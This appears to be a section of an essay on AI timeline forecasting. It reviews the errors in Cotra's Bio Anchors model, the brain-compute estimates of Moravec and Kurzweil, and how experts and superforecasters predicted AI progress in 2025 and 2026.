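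Readers commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue objected that he had treated Moravec unfairly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano quotes a passage in which Moravec expects $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach the same level by 2030. Another commenter found a page headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If that was Moravec's real forecast, it looks far better in late 2026 than most later forecasts.

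Carl Shulman, another participant, defended Cotra's emphasis on computing power. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thinks forecasters should give most attention to the input that has changed most. Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won at less than a thousandth of the cost. But algorithms mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because no affordable amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to that level. The relative importance of hardware therefore depends on the level of ability one is trying to reach.

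### Which number was wrong?

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks 2050 is no longer plausible and asks how a model with so many good assumptions gave a date about 20 years too late. He relies partly on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in Tom Davidson's later version of it, with measurements by Epoch AI.

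Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They became about 200% more efficient, so the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year. Overall, Cotra and Davidson assumed in their models that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year in the early 2020s, but it grew 10.7-fold.

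Cotra relied on a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody can test improvements on a system that doesn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because people have already made most of the simple gains on the easy ones.

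The simplified calculation shows how much the error mattered.

| Growth assumed | Doublings a year | Date for 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's three long-run trends | 1.3 | 2049 |
| The same, but with algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year | 2.5 | 2035 |
| 10.7-fold a year, as measured | 3.4 | 2031 |

Correcting the figure for algorithms moves the date by 14 years. A 1,000-fold error in the comparison with the brain would amount to ten doublings, which take about eight years at Cotra's rates and three years at the measured rate. So the comparison between a computer and a brain, which looks like the strangest part of the forecast, had less effect on the date than an ordinary growth rate. Alexander reports something similar for the full model, where dropping every comparison except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network on tasks lasting hours to days, barely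 changes the result. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, which had given 2043, and got 2030.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's case for a date before 2050 was basically right. Yudkowsky argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find a new approach in the meantime. Alexander says the first happened and sees no sign so far of the second, though that depends on what counts as a new approach. Most of the measured gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 seems to have come from the Transformer replacing an older type of network, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of progress than to a smooth trend.

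A commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422*, a follow-up to the review, found a further problem with Cotra's comparison with biology, which is that it didn't depend on the state of AI research in 2020. Cotra had estimated how far AI would fall short of the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts. Dialysis machines are much less efficient than kidneys, for example, while solar panels are more efficient than leaves. She concluded that AI would need about 300 times as much computation as the brain, give or take a factor of ten, but the same evidence would have produced about the same figure in 2000 or 2040. These cases also bear on Kokotajlo's question about whether flight is typical. Engineers matched bird muscle in the decade when they first flew, but dialysis machines still fall far short of kidneys after more than half a century of use.

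Kokotajlo's own milestone, a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime, has a similar weakness. Engine power and muscle power can be measured in the same unit, but nobody knows how to count a brain's operations. Moravec estimated 10¹³ a second, and Kurzweil, in 2001, estimated 2 × 10¹⁶. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a lifetime comes to 10²² operations on Moravec's figure and 2 × 10²⁵ on Kurzweil's. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more operations than the first total, and training the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, took more than the second. If Kurzweil's estimate is nearer the truth, Shorty's "few years" began recently, and the progress of 2025 and 2026 is about what he would have expected. If Moravec's is nearer, AI has taken rather longer than a few years. Kokotajlo left the terms "size" and "training time" vague on purpose, so it is hard for any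 outcome to prove him wrong.

Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he still defends it as a way to limit the range of reasonable dates. It was useful for that in 2020, when many people thought AGI was centuries away or impossible. However, it gave too little probability to early dates. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

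### How forecasters have done since 2025

Most AI forecasts combine trends, expert opinion and the forecaster's recent reading rather than relying on one comparison with an older technology. Their record gives a standard for judging the analogies, because a 20-year error is weaker evidence against a method if other forecasts were wrong too.

Forecasters have done fairly well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with the scores models had reached by the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

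Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, looked at forecasts from the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

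Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most people, but his forecast for mathematics was far too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. They had passed 32% a year early, unless he and Epoch AI were counting different parts of the benchmark.

Benchmarks can exaggerate this kind of error. Scores often rise slowly, then very quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%, so a forecaster whose timing is off by a few months may miss the score by 50 points. Revenue has no such ceiling, but the revenue forecasts were also too low.

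The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that answered questions in April and May, including when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are much later than the 2030 that Crox got from Davidson's model. However, the panel's milestone is very demanding, because an AI system could transform the economy while remaining worse than good professionals in a few occupations.

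The panel also made shorter-term forecasts, including the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR's November figure of 27 hours isn't directly comparable, because it is for tasks that models complete half the time. But METR also found task lengths doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure grew at the same pace from the spring, it would reach about seven hours by the end of the year, about twice what the panel expected.

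Forecasters can err and revise in either direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that during 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Both study the question full-time and still changed their minds twice in about a year, so a date that rests on a single historical comparison deserves little confidence.

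These scores don't measure how well analogy works as a forecasting method, because nobody recorded which forecasters used analogies. A proper test would repeat Green and Armstrong's experiment with questions about AI, and would have to include analogies that people proposed and later forgot. The comparison with flight is well known partly because aeroplanes worked, and essays about AI are much less likely to mention a technology whose key variable passed the threshold without a breakthrough.
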